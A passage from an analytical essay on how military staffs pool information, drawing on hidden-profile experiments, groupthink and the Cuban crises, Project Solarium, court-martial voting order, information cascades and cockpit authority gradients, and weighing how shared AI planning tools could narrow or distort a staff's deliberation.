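| All three had read every fact | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The groups in the second row did better because they talked more, even though nobody in them had the right answer. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes in discussion and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed spent 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed chose its pilot without mentioning any facts. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

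The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is less certain than that of one who is right. It barely passes the usual test of statistical significance and rests on 14 successful groups. The students had no time limit, and the experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly the best, whereas a military staff never knows this about its options. The students were also defending views they really held, unlike an officer the commander has assigned to object.

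These results are compatible with the finding that groups should keep their preferences to themselves at first, provided officers form different views privately, exchange facts, and only then say which site they favour. If preferences will come out early anyway, it is better that they differ.

### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose each of the five officers asks the same planning tool about the crossing before the meeting. The tool's inputs include the division's order and the map, the sources of the three shared facts, so it recommends the north and cites those facts. Everyone then knows the tool's answer, just as everyone knows that the river is narrow there. Each officer also learns the tool's preference early, and early preferences made Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's participants pay less attention.

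Officers can easily mistake the recommendation for new evidence, though it contains none. If each officer counts it as one more fact, each sees four points for the north and one for the south. Even if the officers share every private fact, the south's lead shrinks from five against three to five against four, and one more seemingly new argument from the tool makes it a tie. In the meeting, five officers may each report that they looked into the question and favor the north, which sounds like five separate opinions. The earlier experiment in which people relied too much on AIs that agreed with one another suggests how persuasive this could be.

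The tool can also remove useful disagreement. Without it, the engineer might have worried enough about the soft bank to favour the south, making the staff like the groups in which one member was right. After everyone has read the tool's answer, the engineer may favour the north like the others, making the staff like the groups that all agreed on the wrong pilot. The figures of 62% and 7% came from students and can't be expected to hold in a headquarters, but the direction of the difference seems likely to.

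The effect may be weaker than it is with colleagues. Officers don't have to be polite to a planning tool, and those who have seen it get travel times wrong may discount what it recommends. Participants in the preference experiments also believed they were hearing from people. If the tool happened to recommend the south, it could play the same role as the one group member who was right.

### An AI that draws out the facts

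An AI could instead help the officers tell one another what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their main prediction and method in advance. They recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had to choose one of three cities to host an international sporting event, and had ten minutes to discuss it by text. Each member's own facts made the second-best city look like the best.

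Some groups had no help. Others saw a single message urging them to share what they knew, or had either a sixth person or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities, and Alsobay and colleagues kept the model from recommending one. The model posted a message every ninety seconds, often calling on a quiet member by nickname, and kept track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the model brought out about 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. In 61% of them every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. But their decisions were no better:

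| Help the group received | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each row, the model's effect on the decision could plausibly be anywhere from 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

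More importantly, the gap between the two columns shows that at least four in ten of the groups with the model had mentioned enough facts to favour the best city, if every fact counts equally, but chose another one. Facts about the city that had looked best at the start were also much more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the others. So mentioning a private fact doesn't ensure that it changes the decision. An AI that says "logistics, we haven't heard from you" may bring the road repairs to the colonel's attention without changing the plan.

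The AI facilitator's manner may have contributed. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and some participants felt rushed or singled out. The groups were also made up of strangers with no leader, whereas a brigade has a commander who makes the decisions.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, used hidden profiles in which a leader questioned three followers, human or AI, and then answered alone. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. The better leaders asked more questions but did not use more words. The puzzles were easier than the river crossing because they did not start the leader with a tempting wrong answer. But the result makes it plausible that a colonel who asks each section what it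 knows would do more than a facilitator who reminds everyone to speak.

### An AI with every section's data

The best case for a common AI is that nobody would have to speak up. If every section entered its estimate into one system, the system would hold all eight facts, with the shy captain's road report alongside the colonel's map. Some evidence supports a modest version of this. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* describes an experiment in which people working on hidden profiles were more likely to spot the best and worst options when they listed all the information and arranged it by option. A language model could draft such a list in seconds.

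Whether this works depends mainly on which facts staff enter into the tool. In the river-crossing table, the count favours the south only if they enter at least four of the five private facts. With three the count is tied, and with two the tool recommends the north. The private facts are also the most likely to be missing. The logistics officer, for example, may have heard about the road from a driver that morning. If the intelligence officer's source is secret, nobody could enter the enemy reserve into GenAI.mil, which is unclassified.

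A tool that has only some of the staff's information could be worse than no tool. Its recommendation of the north would carry authority because it supposedly holds every section's data, and an officer who assumes it already includes the road report has little reason to mention that report.

A recommendation would again give everyone an early preference, so the AI should instead list the facts for staff to look at first. A useful list would put each fact under the site it favours, name the section that supplied it, and leave a visible blank where a section has supplied nothing. Each section head could then check one line in a minute or so. The staff would need the list at step 3, before anyone has settled on a site, since people who have already chosen tend to explain away facts that don't fit their choice. The groups choosing a host city still picked the wrong one even though their facilitator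 kept a running scoreboard, so the list should probably come with a rule that someone answers each fact against the favoured site before the commander chooses.

### One model in many headquarters

The same problem can spread beyond a single staff, affecting how a division checks its brigades' plans and how neighbouring brigades compare theirs. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which common AI systems could reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. They base this warning on the work of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, not on measurements of how staffs now think.

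The arithmetic supports their worry. If three headquarters each have a 20% chance of missing a plan's main flaw, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, and 20% of the time if they all accept the answer of one model that misses it just as often. The real figure should be somewhere in between, because officers bring their own knowledge and ask different questions, and the same model can give different answers, as Denzel's planners found. An opponent might also benefit by putting the same map into a similar model and guessing that the brigade will cross in the north.

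Using models from different companies would help with mistakes peculiar to one of them, but it would do little in the river example. A second model given the same order and map would have the same three facts in favor of the north, and would probably recommend it too. The division would get a more useful second opinion by giving its model the logistics officer's road report.

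## Competing advisers from the Bay of Pigs to the missile crisis

Most people in the hidden-profile experiments were strangers with no reason to hold back, whereas presidents' advisers know one another well and have far more at stake. Some advisers have sat through meetings without pressing an objection they thought decisive. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave the best-known explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which he revised in 1982. Alexander George, a political scientist, published a different scheme in 1972. Both men wanted presidents to hear competing advice. Eisenhower had used a more elaborate method in 1953, assigning separate teams to each build a complete strategy.

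### The Bay of Pigs and groupthink

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to start a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. The planners had assumed that the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about eighty miles away, across swamp.

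Several people around President Kennedy had doubts about the invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed it in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and to stop pushing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had reported to the president that an earlier version of the plan had a "fair chance" of success. This sounded like mild approval, but the general who chose those words later said he meant odds of about three to one against.

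Janis's central claim, quoted in Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, is that critical thinking is most at risk in policy-making groups whose members get on well. He blamed closeness among the members, isolation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, and the lack of a methodical way of working. Members of such a group feel they cannot fail, take the morality of their cause for granted, explain away warnings and censor their own doubts. Some also shield the leader from dissent, as Robert Kennedy did. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, in their critical review *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), note that Janis chose the word "groupthink" to be insulting and that it sounds like Orwell's "doublethink".

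Groupthink differs from deference to rank because nobody in the group has to be afraid. Members keep quiet to preserve a group they value. Janis's main remedies therefore try to make disagreement a normal part of belonging:

- The leader describes the problem without saying which answer he or she prefers. By April 1961, Schlesinger had heard that the president had already decided.
- The leader asks every member to act as a critic and accepts criticism in return. In 1961, the CIA officers who had designed the invasion were also the main people judging it.
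- Separate groups work on the same question under different leaders, then compare their answers.
- Members consult trusted colleagues and invite outside experts to challenge them. Secrecy had kept many of the government's own analysts of Cuba away from the invasion plan.
- Once the group has reached a preliminary agreement, it holds a second-chance meeting at which members voice any remaining doubts.

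Janis also recommended an appointed dissenter, or devil's advocate.

### What Kennedy did in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, which argued for most of a week before he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis are now taught together as a standard lesson in management courses. Saylor Academy's *Introduction and Overview*, for example, presents them as the same group working under closed and then open leadership.

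Kennedy used versions of most of Janis's remedies. He stayed away from some early meetings, which let people speak more freely, though he also needed to keep up his public schedule so that nobody would suspect a crisis. Two subgroups wrote out the cases for a blockade and for an air strike, then exchanged papers and criticised each other's work. Outsiders such as Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, joined the discussion. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, recalled that members changed their minds more than once that week, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Group Decision Making* lists as one sign that the group avoided groupthink. The nearest thing to a second-chance meeting came on 21 October, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, when he asked the air force general who would have led a strike whether it could destroy all the missiles. The general said he could not promise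 that.

Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in 1997, and Sheldon Stern, the longtime historian at the Kennedy Library, later used the recordings to challenge Robert Kennedy's account in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, which the tapes contradict on several points.

The president favored an attack on the first day, when he said, "We're going to take out these missiles", and the argument was over how large it should be. Robert Kennedy presented himself in his memoir as an early opponent of an air strike, but that same day he wondered aloud about finding a pretext for an invasion. On 27 October, the president wanted to accept a Soviet offer to trade the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey, and most of his advisers argued against it. He then settled the matter with a smaller group, had his brother promise the Soviet ambassador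 that the missiles in Turkey would go, and hid the promise from the rest of ExComm. Because the main dissenter in the final days was the president himself, the episode offers little evidence of how a junior staff member's dissent would have fared.

On 20 October, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering the Soviets concessions, including the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and his colleagues attacked him for it. After the crisis, an unnamed official told the *Saturday Evening Post* that "Adlai wanted a Munich", comparing him to the politicians who had appeased Hitler. By then, Kennedy had secretly made much the same trade. Stevenson had formed his own judgment and taken it to Kennedy, but the procedures that helped the group did not protect him afterwards.

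Kennedy's advisers held several of the early meetings without him at the State Department, where nobody was recording, so the tapes cannot show whether they spoke more freely in his absence.

The two crises also began differently. In 1961 the CIA brought Kennedy a finished plan inherited from the previous administration, with exiles already in training, so anyone with doubts had to argue for stopping a plan already in motion. In 1962 his advisers started with a problem and had to develop the options themselves. This difference probably accounts for some of the improvement that people credit to better procedure. A staff that receives a complete course of action from an AI tool is closer to the position of Kennedy's advisers in April 1961.

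### How well the theory survived testing

Janis's evidence was a set of stories about decisions whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find groupthink behind the disasters and open debate behind the successes. One of the stronger studies in James Esser's 1998 review of later research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is a 1979 analysis by Philip Tetlock. Tetlock compared leaders' public statements in cases that Janis had called groupthink, such as the Bay of Pigs, with statements from the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, the postwar aid programme for Europe. As the theory predicts, leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more. Contrary to the theory, they were no more negative about their opponents. Tetlock's method does not rely on one author's narrative, but leaders may simplify in public what they have argued over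 carefully in private.

The laboratory results were mixed. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave student teams leaders she had trained to be either open or directive. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no clear difference, although closeness was central to Janis's theory. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis, who also reviewed the field in 1998, were more critical than Esser. Experiments had rarely produced the whole pattern that Janis described, and Turner and Pratkanis thought the idea was far more popular than its evidence justified.

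The part about leaders has held up best. It also fits the finding that groups do worse when members learn one another's preferences before exchanging facts. So a colonel has good reason to keep quiet about the northern crossing until the sections have reported, and rather little reason to worry that the officers get on too well.

### George's multiple advocacy

Janis wanted to improve the discussion within one group. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, started from the disagreements that already exist between government departments, and wanted to turn them into a balanced debate in front of the president. If the departments were left alone, the strongest would win, or they would strike a bargain and bring the president an agreed recommendation. George therefore describes a "mixed system", in which the departments argue but someone at the centre manages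 the argument.

George set three conditions. First, advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, analysts, access to the president and skill in argument, and the president should make up any shortfall. Second, somebody at the president's level has to oversee the process. George wanted a neutral manager, whom later writers call the custodian, to do this. Third, there must be enough time to debate.

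He listed nine ways the process can break down. In one, the president depends on a single channel for information. In another, only the people who favour an option have examined its main assumptions, as happened with the CIA and the Bay of Pigs. In a third, the president is impressed that advisers agree but does not ask how firm the agreement is or how they reached it.

Critics mainly questioned whether the scheme was practical. One doubted that a custodian would have enough power to do the job, noting that Robert Cutler, the Eisenhower aide George used as a model, seemed to have had much less influence than the role requires. It is also hard to measure whether two advocates have equal resources. George defended the idea in his *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972), which includes the missile crisis among the cases where multiple advocacy helped.

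Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern reviewed the research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices like multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors, but that presidents had applied them so unevenly that the method was hard to evaluate. George was assessing his own proposal, so his admission of this difficulty probably deserves more weight than his praise. The review also treats destructive conflict among advisers as being as dangerous as conformity, and a president who invites argument may get too much of it.

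### Project Solarium

When Eisenhower took office in 1953, he thought the existing strategy towards the Soviet Union was too expensive and too narrowly military. On 8 May he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met in the White House solarium and agreed to have teams work out competing strategies. Team A's strategy was to continue containment, which meant limiting Soviet expansion while avoiding general war. Team B's was to draw a line around the free world and threaten general war if Soviet-bloc forces crossed it. Team C's was to try to roll back Soviet power through political, economic, covert and some military pressure. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Advise the President* (2025) describes each team's job as making the best possible arguments for one course of action.

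A separate panel wrote detailed terms of reference for each alternative. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025) report in *Project Solarium* that Cutler wanted the teams to cover everything that goes into planning a major campaign, including forces, money, casualties, timetables and what to do with a territory after winning it. Each team had seven members, drawn mostly from the armed forces, the diplomatic service and intelligence. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised containment, led Team A. He was an authentic advocate, arguing for a policy he believed in.

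Solarium met George's conditions unusually well, nineteen years before he wrote them down. All the teams started from the same documents and briefings. The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* also gave them a shared technical staff, including one adviser on logistics and another on costs, and called for a panel to criticise two drafts before the president heard anything. Cutler records in his *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* that Eisenhower wanted each team to have two hours at the presentations, with all questions held until late afternoon so that they wouldn't take time from later teams. The project took about six weeks.

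The teams' independence is less certain. Smith and colleagues say that they worked in isolation until they first rehearsed their arguments. But the plan of May 1953 called for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas, and in July the teams told Cutler that they knew from six weeks' association that they could not agree. They probably worked separately enough to build different strategies while still knowing what the others thought.

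At the presentations of 16 July, Team C argued that the Soviet Union would not fall apart unaided and that the United States had to shake it apart, according to the summary Lay circulated in his *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*. Team A saw signs that the Soviet Union might change, and asked what anyone would put in place of its government after winning a war. The choice depended on what the Russians wanted, which the teams disagreed about and no comparison of costs and forces could settle. A single staff writing three options would quite possibly have based all three on one view of Soviet intentions, and the president would not have seen that his choice depended on which view he accepted.

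The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* include Cutler's account of how the exercise then ran into trouble. Eisenhower said he had never attended a more persuasive staff presentation, told the teams that their similarities mattered more than their differences, and asked them to combine their best features into one policy. After he left, the teams refused, saying they could write a watered-down compromise but would not really agree with it. Cutler reported this to Eisenhower, who "seemed very put out" and left him to resolve the matter. The council's staff then wrote summaries, members of each team checked them, and the normal committees took over. This process led to a strategy paper, NSC 162/2, in October.

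Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, describes competing accounts of what the teams changed. William Pickett, the historian whose request helped declassify the documents in 1985, traced three of the five main points in a July draft of the strategy to Team A, one to Team B and one to Team C. A journalist who wrote about the project in 1956 saw only a combination of A and B, and Kennan believed his own policy was the one Eisenhower had adopted.

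Eisenhower may also have known roughly where he wanted to end up. Andrew Goodpaster, a member of Team C who later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, said Eisenhower put him there to moderate the team. Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought Eisenhower wanted officials to hear him announce the direction in person. On that reading, the teams served partly to win over a divided government. The exercise would still have been useful, since officials who had heard the best case for rollback would better understand why the president rejected it. But this possibility makes Solarium weaker evidence that competing teams change a leader's mind.

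No administration, including Eisenhower's own, made the method routine. Its reputation grew decades later, and Hudson credits much of that to Goodpaster's interviews. No one can know what Eisenhower would have chosen if he had been given an ordinary staff paper instead. A military headquarters would struggle to copy an exercise that used 21 senior people for six weeks. A corps or theatre headquarters planning months ahead might manage three teams of three for a few days.

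### When one of the advisers is an AI

Some scholars of security policy argue that governments may fall into an AI version of groupthink, in which officials trust a machine's recommendations more than they should. These scholars want training, procedures for challenging the output, and records of who used it at each stage. Others hope that AI will counter groupthink by pointing out evidence that analysts have missed or correcting leaders' misperceptions of an adversary. Both views are arguments by analogy, not findings about how staffs behave.

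The analogy is also loose. Janis's advisers kept quiet to protect their standing with colleagues, but an officer who accepts a tool's answer has no standing with the tool to protect. That is closer to automation bias. Both can occur when every section has already agreed with the AI, because objecting to the tool then means objecting to colleagues. Even then, Janis's remedies would need changing, because the recommendation stays on everyone's screen after a colonel leaves the room to let people talk. The equivalent of an impartial leader would be a tool that lists options without ranking them until the sections have spoken.

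George's conditions are more useful here because they concern unequal advocates. Suppose the brigade's tool takes a minute to produce ten pages supporting the northern crossing, with timings and a fires plan, while the logistics officer has written half a page on the weak road. The colonel could reasonably take the ten pages as better staff work, although the half page contains the more important fact.

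A commander could make up the difference in at least three ways:

- Every option gets the same number of pages and the same minutes of briefing, as the Solarium teams had two hours each. This limits the AI's volume but not its polish.
- The logistics officer uses the tool too, to turn the road report into a full plan for the south. This does more to equalise the two cases. However, the model may bring the same mistaken assumptions to the southern plan, so the officer should write down the main idea first.
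- The AI writes the case for every option. This is the cheapest, and the options would look equally good on paper. But they could share an omission, like Denzel's several framings, whereas Kennan's team and Team C disagreed about the Russians and said so.

The AI also changes the balance of influence among the human officers. The plans section usually runs the tool, decides what goes into it and sees the answer first. This gives it an advantage over the other sections, similar to the one George worried about in departments with more analysts and better access to the president.

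The executive officer would serve as George's neutral manager. That role breaks down if the executive officer has the same AI tool write the comparison of options, because the tool is then judging its own recommendation. Asking the tool to check its own plan has a similar fault, since only the tool that proposed the plan has then examined its assumptions. The staff college officers who accepted their model's explanation of its own ruling were in roughly this position. A better check would come from the section responsible for the relevant fact, so that the logistics officer, rather than the tool, confirms that the northern road will carry the trucks.

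AI could give commanders more time to hear competing advice. If a tool saves the brigade three hours of drafting, the commander could spend one of them hearing the case for each crossing. The risk is that headquarters will use the saved time to issue orders sooner. That is often right, because subordinate units need the time too, but if the commander always chooses speed, advisers will have less opportunity to argue, even though they can write more.

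Questioning is harder to equalise. Eisenhower could ask Kennan what would happen if containment failed and learn something from how he answered, because Kennan knew the subject and had staked his reputation on the policy. A language model can fluently defend either crossing, so the colonel learns much less from a confident answer. To address this, an officer could present the AI's option and answer for it. That officer would need to have worked through the plan, including the roads, and the colonel could have the logistics officer ask the first question.

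## Juniors speak first in courts-martial, and co-pilots challenge captains

Letting the logistics officer ask the first question about the AI's plan means a captain speaks before the colonel. Military courts adopted a similar rule of having junior members speak first centuries ago, because the officers judging a case hold different ranks and may serve under one another after the trial. Airlines took up the problem of rank later, after accidents in which junior crew members knew what was wrong and the captain did not act on it.

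### How military courts limit the influence of rank

A court-martial is a military trial whose members act roughly as a jury. The American Articles of War of 1806 required voting to begin with "the youngest in commission", meaning the newest officer. The idea is much older. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) cites the Talmud's rule for capital cases in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, where the lesser judges gave their opinions first.

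In 1920 Congress replaced the Army's custom with a secret written ballot, which courts-martial still use. Under the current statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the junior member counts the votes and the president of the court checks the count. Rule 921 of the Manual for Courts-Martial also forbids members from using superior rank to control how others judge the case.

Speaking order, voting order and secrecy protect against different things:

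| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors speak first | A junior's view of the case, before a senior's opinion can change it | Seniors know who disagreed with them |
| Juniors vote first | A junior's vote, from the pull of a senior's vote | The discussion may already have shown what the seniors want |
| Secret ballot | The voter, from reprisal or embarrassment | The ballot gives no reasons, and the voter may already have given way during the discussion |

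According to a reference work that Ottaviani and Sørensen quote, US Supreme Court justices used to discuss a case in order from most senior to most junior, then vote in the reverse order. The most junior justice had therefore heard the others' views before casting the first vote.

In 1984 the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review considered a trial whose members had skipped the secret ballot. One side argued that this had done no harm, since the surviving members testified that rank, "the evil which the secret written ballot guards against", had not influenced them. Judge LeCornu's opinion nevertheless describes the missing ballot as the "prevailing" ground of appeal. The members' assurances were weak evidence. The shoppers who read AI summaries were often wrong about what had swayed them, and a captain has an additional reason not to admit being swayed by a colonel.

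Nobody can easily check whether members obey the ban on using rank, either. *To Privilege or Not to Privilege*, a law review article, explains that the military rules of evidence prevent members from testifying about what they said in deliberations. The ballot works even if nobody detects a senior member using rank to influence others.

A secret ballot suits a court because the members have all heard the same evidence and their votes decide the case. In the brigade, it would reduce the logistics officer's knowledge of the road to one unexplained vote. Anonymous written objections avoid this because they can include reasons. Speaking order is the court practice that fits a briefing most easily, though it also has weaknesses.

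### How a cascade forms

Even in a group without fear or rank, the first speakers can keep the rest from voicing their own opinions. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose the northern and southern crossings look equally good at first, and each of five officers has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. The officers speak one at a time and say only which site they favour.

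1. The first officer's evidence points north, and the officer says so. The odds for the north are now 7 to 3.
2. The second officer's evidence also points north. Independent opinions multiply the odds, so they rise to 49 to 9, or more than 5 to 1.
3. The third officer's evidence points south. It is worth 7 to 3 against the north, which isn't enough to overturn two colleagues. The officer concludes that the evidence is probably misleading and says "north".
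4. The fourth officer realises that the third would have said "north" either way, and so learns nothing from it. The fourth faces the same odds of 49 to 9 and also says "north", whatever the evidence.
5. The fifth does the same.

The colonel hears five recommendations but only two independent opinions. The last three officers acted reasonably, at least if they wanted to name the likelier site. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care only about their reputations would behave the same way. Such experts can't be sure how good their own information is, so when it contradicts everything they have heard, they assume it is wrong and keep it to themselves to avoid embarrassment.

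Speaking in turn reduces accuracy only slightly in a small staff of equals. Five officers who speak in turn lead the colonel to the right site 82% of the time, compared with 84% if all five give their own opinions. With 21 officers, the figures are 84% and 97%, because the cascade wastes nearly everything the later speakers know.

### When the junior should not go first

Ottaviani and Sørensen asked which speaking order gets the most information out of a committee. Starting with the best-informed member is usually a mistake because, unless that person knows more than all the others combined, the rest will agree and their information is lost. This is the usual argument for putting juniors first.

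But junior-first can fail too. In one of their examples, four experts are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose they are staff officers and speak in that order:

- The two weakest both say "north", which makes the odds 3 to 1.
- The 74% officer also favours the north. But this officer's opinion is worth only 2.8 to 1, too little to overturn the others, so he or she would have said "north" regardless. The listeners learn nothing from it.
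- The 83% officer favours the south. That opinion is worth 5 to 1, enough to outweigh the first two, so the colonel chooses the south.

Together, the three officers who favoured the north had evidence worth about 8 to 1, so the north was the better choice. If the strongest officer had spoken third, the odds would then have favoured the south, the 74% officer's opinion would have mattered again, and the colonel would have chosen the north. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore suggest starting with the least informed and leaving until last anyone whom the discussion so far would lead to conform. This improves on the simple rule but doesn't always work. With five or more experts who know nearly the same amount, there may be no order that brings out everything they know.

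Junior-first is also worse when opinion already leans one way before anyone speaks, because a junior who can't overturn that lean will go along with it. If a better-informed colleague speaks first, they can credibly disagree and reopen the question, so that the junior's view can make a difference. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on a similar model with two experts, finds that senior-first generally pools information better than junior-first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak does better than either.

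Several assumptions of these mathematical models fit a headquarters badly. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, each expert speaks once, everyone knows how reliable the others are, and nobody can prove a claim. In a headquarters, the logistics officer can show everyone the road report, which may stop a cascade immediately. The model also ranks experts by knowledge, but the captain who knows the most about the road may be the lowest-ranking person in the room. Under the model, that captain should wait to avoid silencing others, while the courts' concern about rank implies that the captain should speak first. The courts' reason seems stronger in a brigade, since colonels seldom fall silent because a captain has spoken.

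### What experiments add

Few experiments have directly tested speaking order by rank. In *Social Network Hierarchy and Rational Group Decision Making*, Richey and Brosnan put 176 people into groups of five to answer a logic question and gave two-thirds of the groups a randomly chosen leader. Groups with leaders conformed to them, which shows that even an arbitrary rank can influence a group. But the study compared groups with and without leaders, not different speaking orders.

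A cockpit experiment comes closer. Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, asked student pilots near the end of their training whether they would land or go around (break off the approach and try again). According to a summary on Psych Safety, only 17 students took part, judging 50 landing situations that ranged from safe to extremely risky. They first decided alone. Then they met a uniformed Air France captain, who shook their hands and told an invented story about landing successfully in bad conditions. After that, they made a private decision about each landing, heard the captain's choice and gave a final answer.

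The captain chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations. *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*, Fabre's account of the work in The Conversation, reports that the students' landing rate rose by 19% in moderately risky situations and 15% in highly risky ones. In the highly risky situations, they changed their minds only after they heard the captain's decision, and those who saw him as more authoritative followed him more. Letting the students speak first would have protected their judgment in those situations.

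In the moderately risky situations, the students' private decisions had already shifted before the captain said anything. Fabre suggests that the students wanted to impress the captain. They also knew from his story what kind of pilot he was. So a colonel known to like bold plans may still influence the staff even when speaking last. The captain's influence also did some good in extremely risky situations, where many students gave up on landing when he chose to go around, though in 8% of cases they still insisted on landing.

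### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and heard a loud thump. The lights did not confirm that the gear had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew looked into the problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

About 25 minutes before the crash, the captain asked the flight engineer for figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air. The engineer answered that this would leave them very low on fuel. The plane could still have reached the runway, but the captain went on with the preparations, although the landing gear was in fact down and locked. When the engines began to fail, he said they couldn't reach Troutdale, a smaller airport nearby. The first officer replied, "We can't make anything." The plane came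 down in a suburb and ten people died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding properly to his crew's warnings. It added that the other two men had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or had failed to get it across. The engineer had formed a judgment and told the captain in time, but he had stated a fact without recommending an action, such as "we need to land now".

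Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for the difference in status that makes such corrections hard. When the gradient is steep, a first officer hints instead of objecting, and the captain takes the hint as background information. The gradient can also be too shallow. Fabre thinks a hierarchy works best for flight crews, and describes an accident in which a captain landed under indirect pressure from his first officer.

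### What crew resource management changed

After the Portland crash, the Board recommended training junior crew to be assertive and captains to use their crews' contributions. Airlines developed this into crew resource management (CRM), which spread from the early 1980s. It teaches captains to ask for objections and answer them, and junior crew to name the problem, propose an action and repeat themselves if nothing happens.

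Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, tested the common belief that accidents happen because juniors stay silent. They analysed transcripts of 172 cockpit voice recordings from accidents between 1962 and 2018, containing more than 14,000 turns of speech by flight crews, and marked each time someone raised a hazard and how the others responded. Crew members spoke up in all but two of the accidents. In 33 accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings. Crew members tended to speak up less when colleagues listened poorly, but poor listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation in speaking up. Crews in later accidents, after crew resource management (CRM) began, raised fewer concerns but got better responses.

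The sample contains only accidents, so it omits flights that a first officer saved by speaking up. The trend over time can't isolate the effect of training, since aircraft and procedures also changed. Noort and colleagues report highly significant results showing that captains got better responses than juniors and that listening improved after CRM, but the test statistics printed beside these results would normally be far from significant. This may be a misprint, but it makes the size of both effects uncertain.

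Their coding can also count a response as good when it came too late to help. They class the first officer's "We can't make anything" as a warning that got immediate action, because the captain then had him declare an emergency, but by that time nobody could save the flight.

The better listening appeared mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept inequality of rank as natural. Juniors at those airlines also spoke up more. The United States is fairly egalitarian, but an American military headquarters has a much steeper formal hierarchy than a cockpit, so it is hard to say which group of airlines it resembles.

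Silence is much more common outside accidents. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who reported staying silent in half the situations where they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers (who head the cabin crew) were silent most often. HuffPost reports that first officers feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging the working relationship. The industry had for decades trained its crews to speak up.

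The two results are compatible because Noort and colleagues recorded whether anyone spoke up at least once during a disaster, while Bienefeld and Grote asked about each occasion when someone had a concern. Danger probably also overcomes embarrassment in a disaster. Planning a river crossing is more like an ordinary flight, because the embarrassment is immediate and the danger is a day or more away.

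Airlines also give the junior pilot some formal power. According to Fabre, if either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew must perform one. First officers still call for one less often than captains do. A brigade could borrow the rule by letting any section head hold up the choice of site until someone has answered an objection, but this right alone will not be enough if juniors seldom use it.

### When the AI is on the first slide

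If the first slide shows an AI tool's recommendation, the staff sees it before any officer speaks, so having the captains speak before the colonel no longer means their views come first.

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time and everyone knows it, so its recommendation of the north puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor. An officer who is right 70% of the time can shift those odds by a factor of only 7 to 3. The most junior officer, whose evidence points south, reasonably concludes that the north is still more likely to be right and recommends it. Every other officer of the same ability does the same, so the colonel hears four officers support the tool and learns nothing about what their own evidence showed.

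With four such officers and the tool, all making unrelated errors, the chance that the colonel picks the right site depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Chance of choosing the right site |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation comes first, then the officers speak in turn | 80% |
| The officers speak in turn, then the AI's recommendation comes | 84% |
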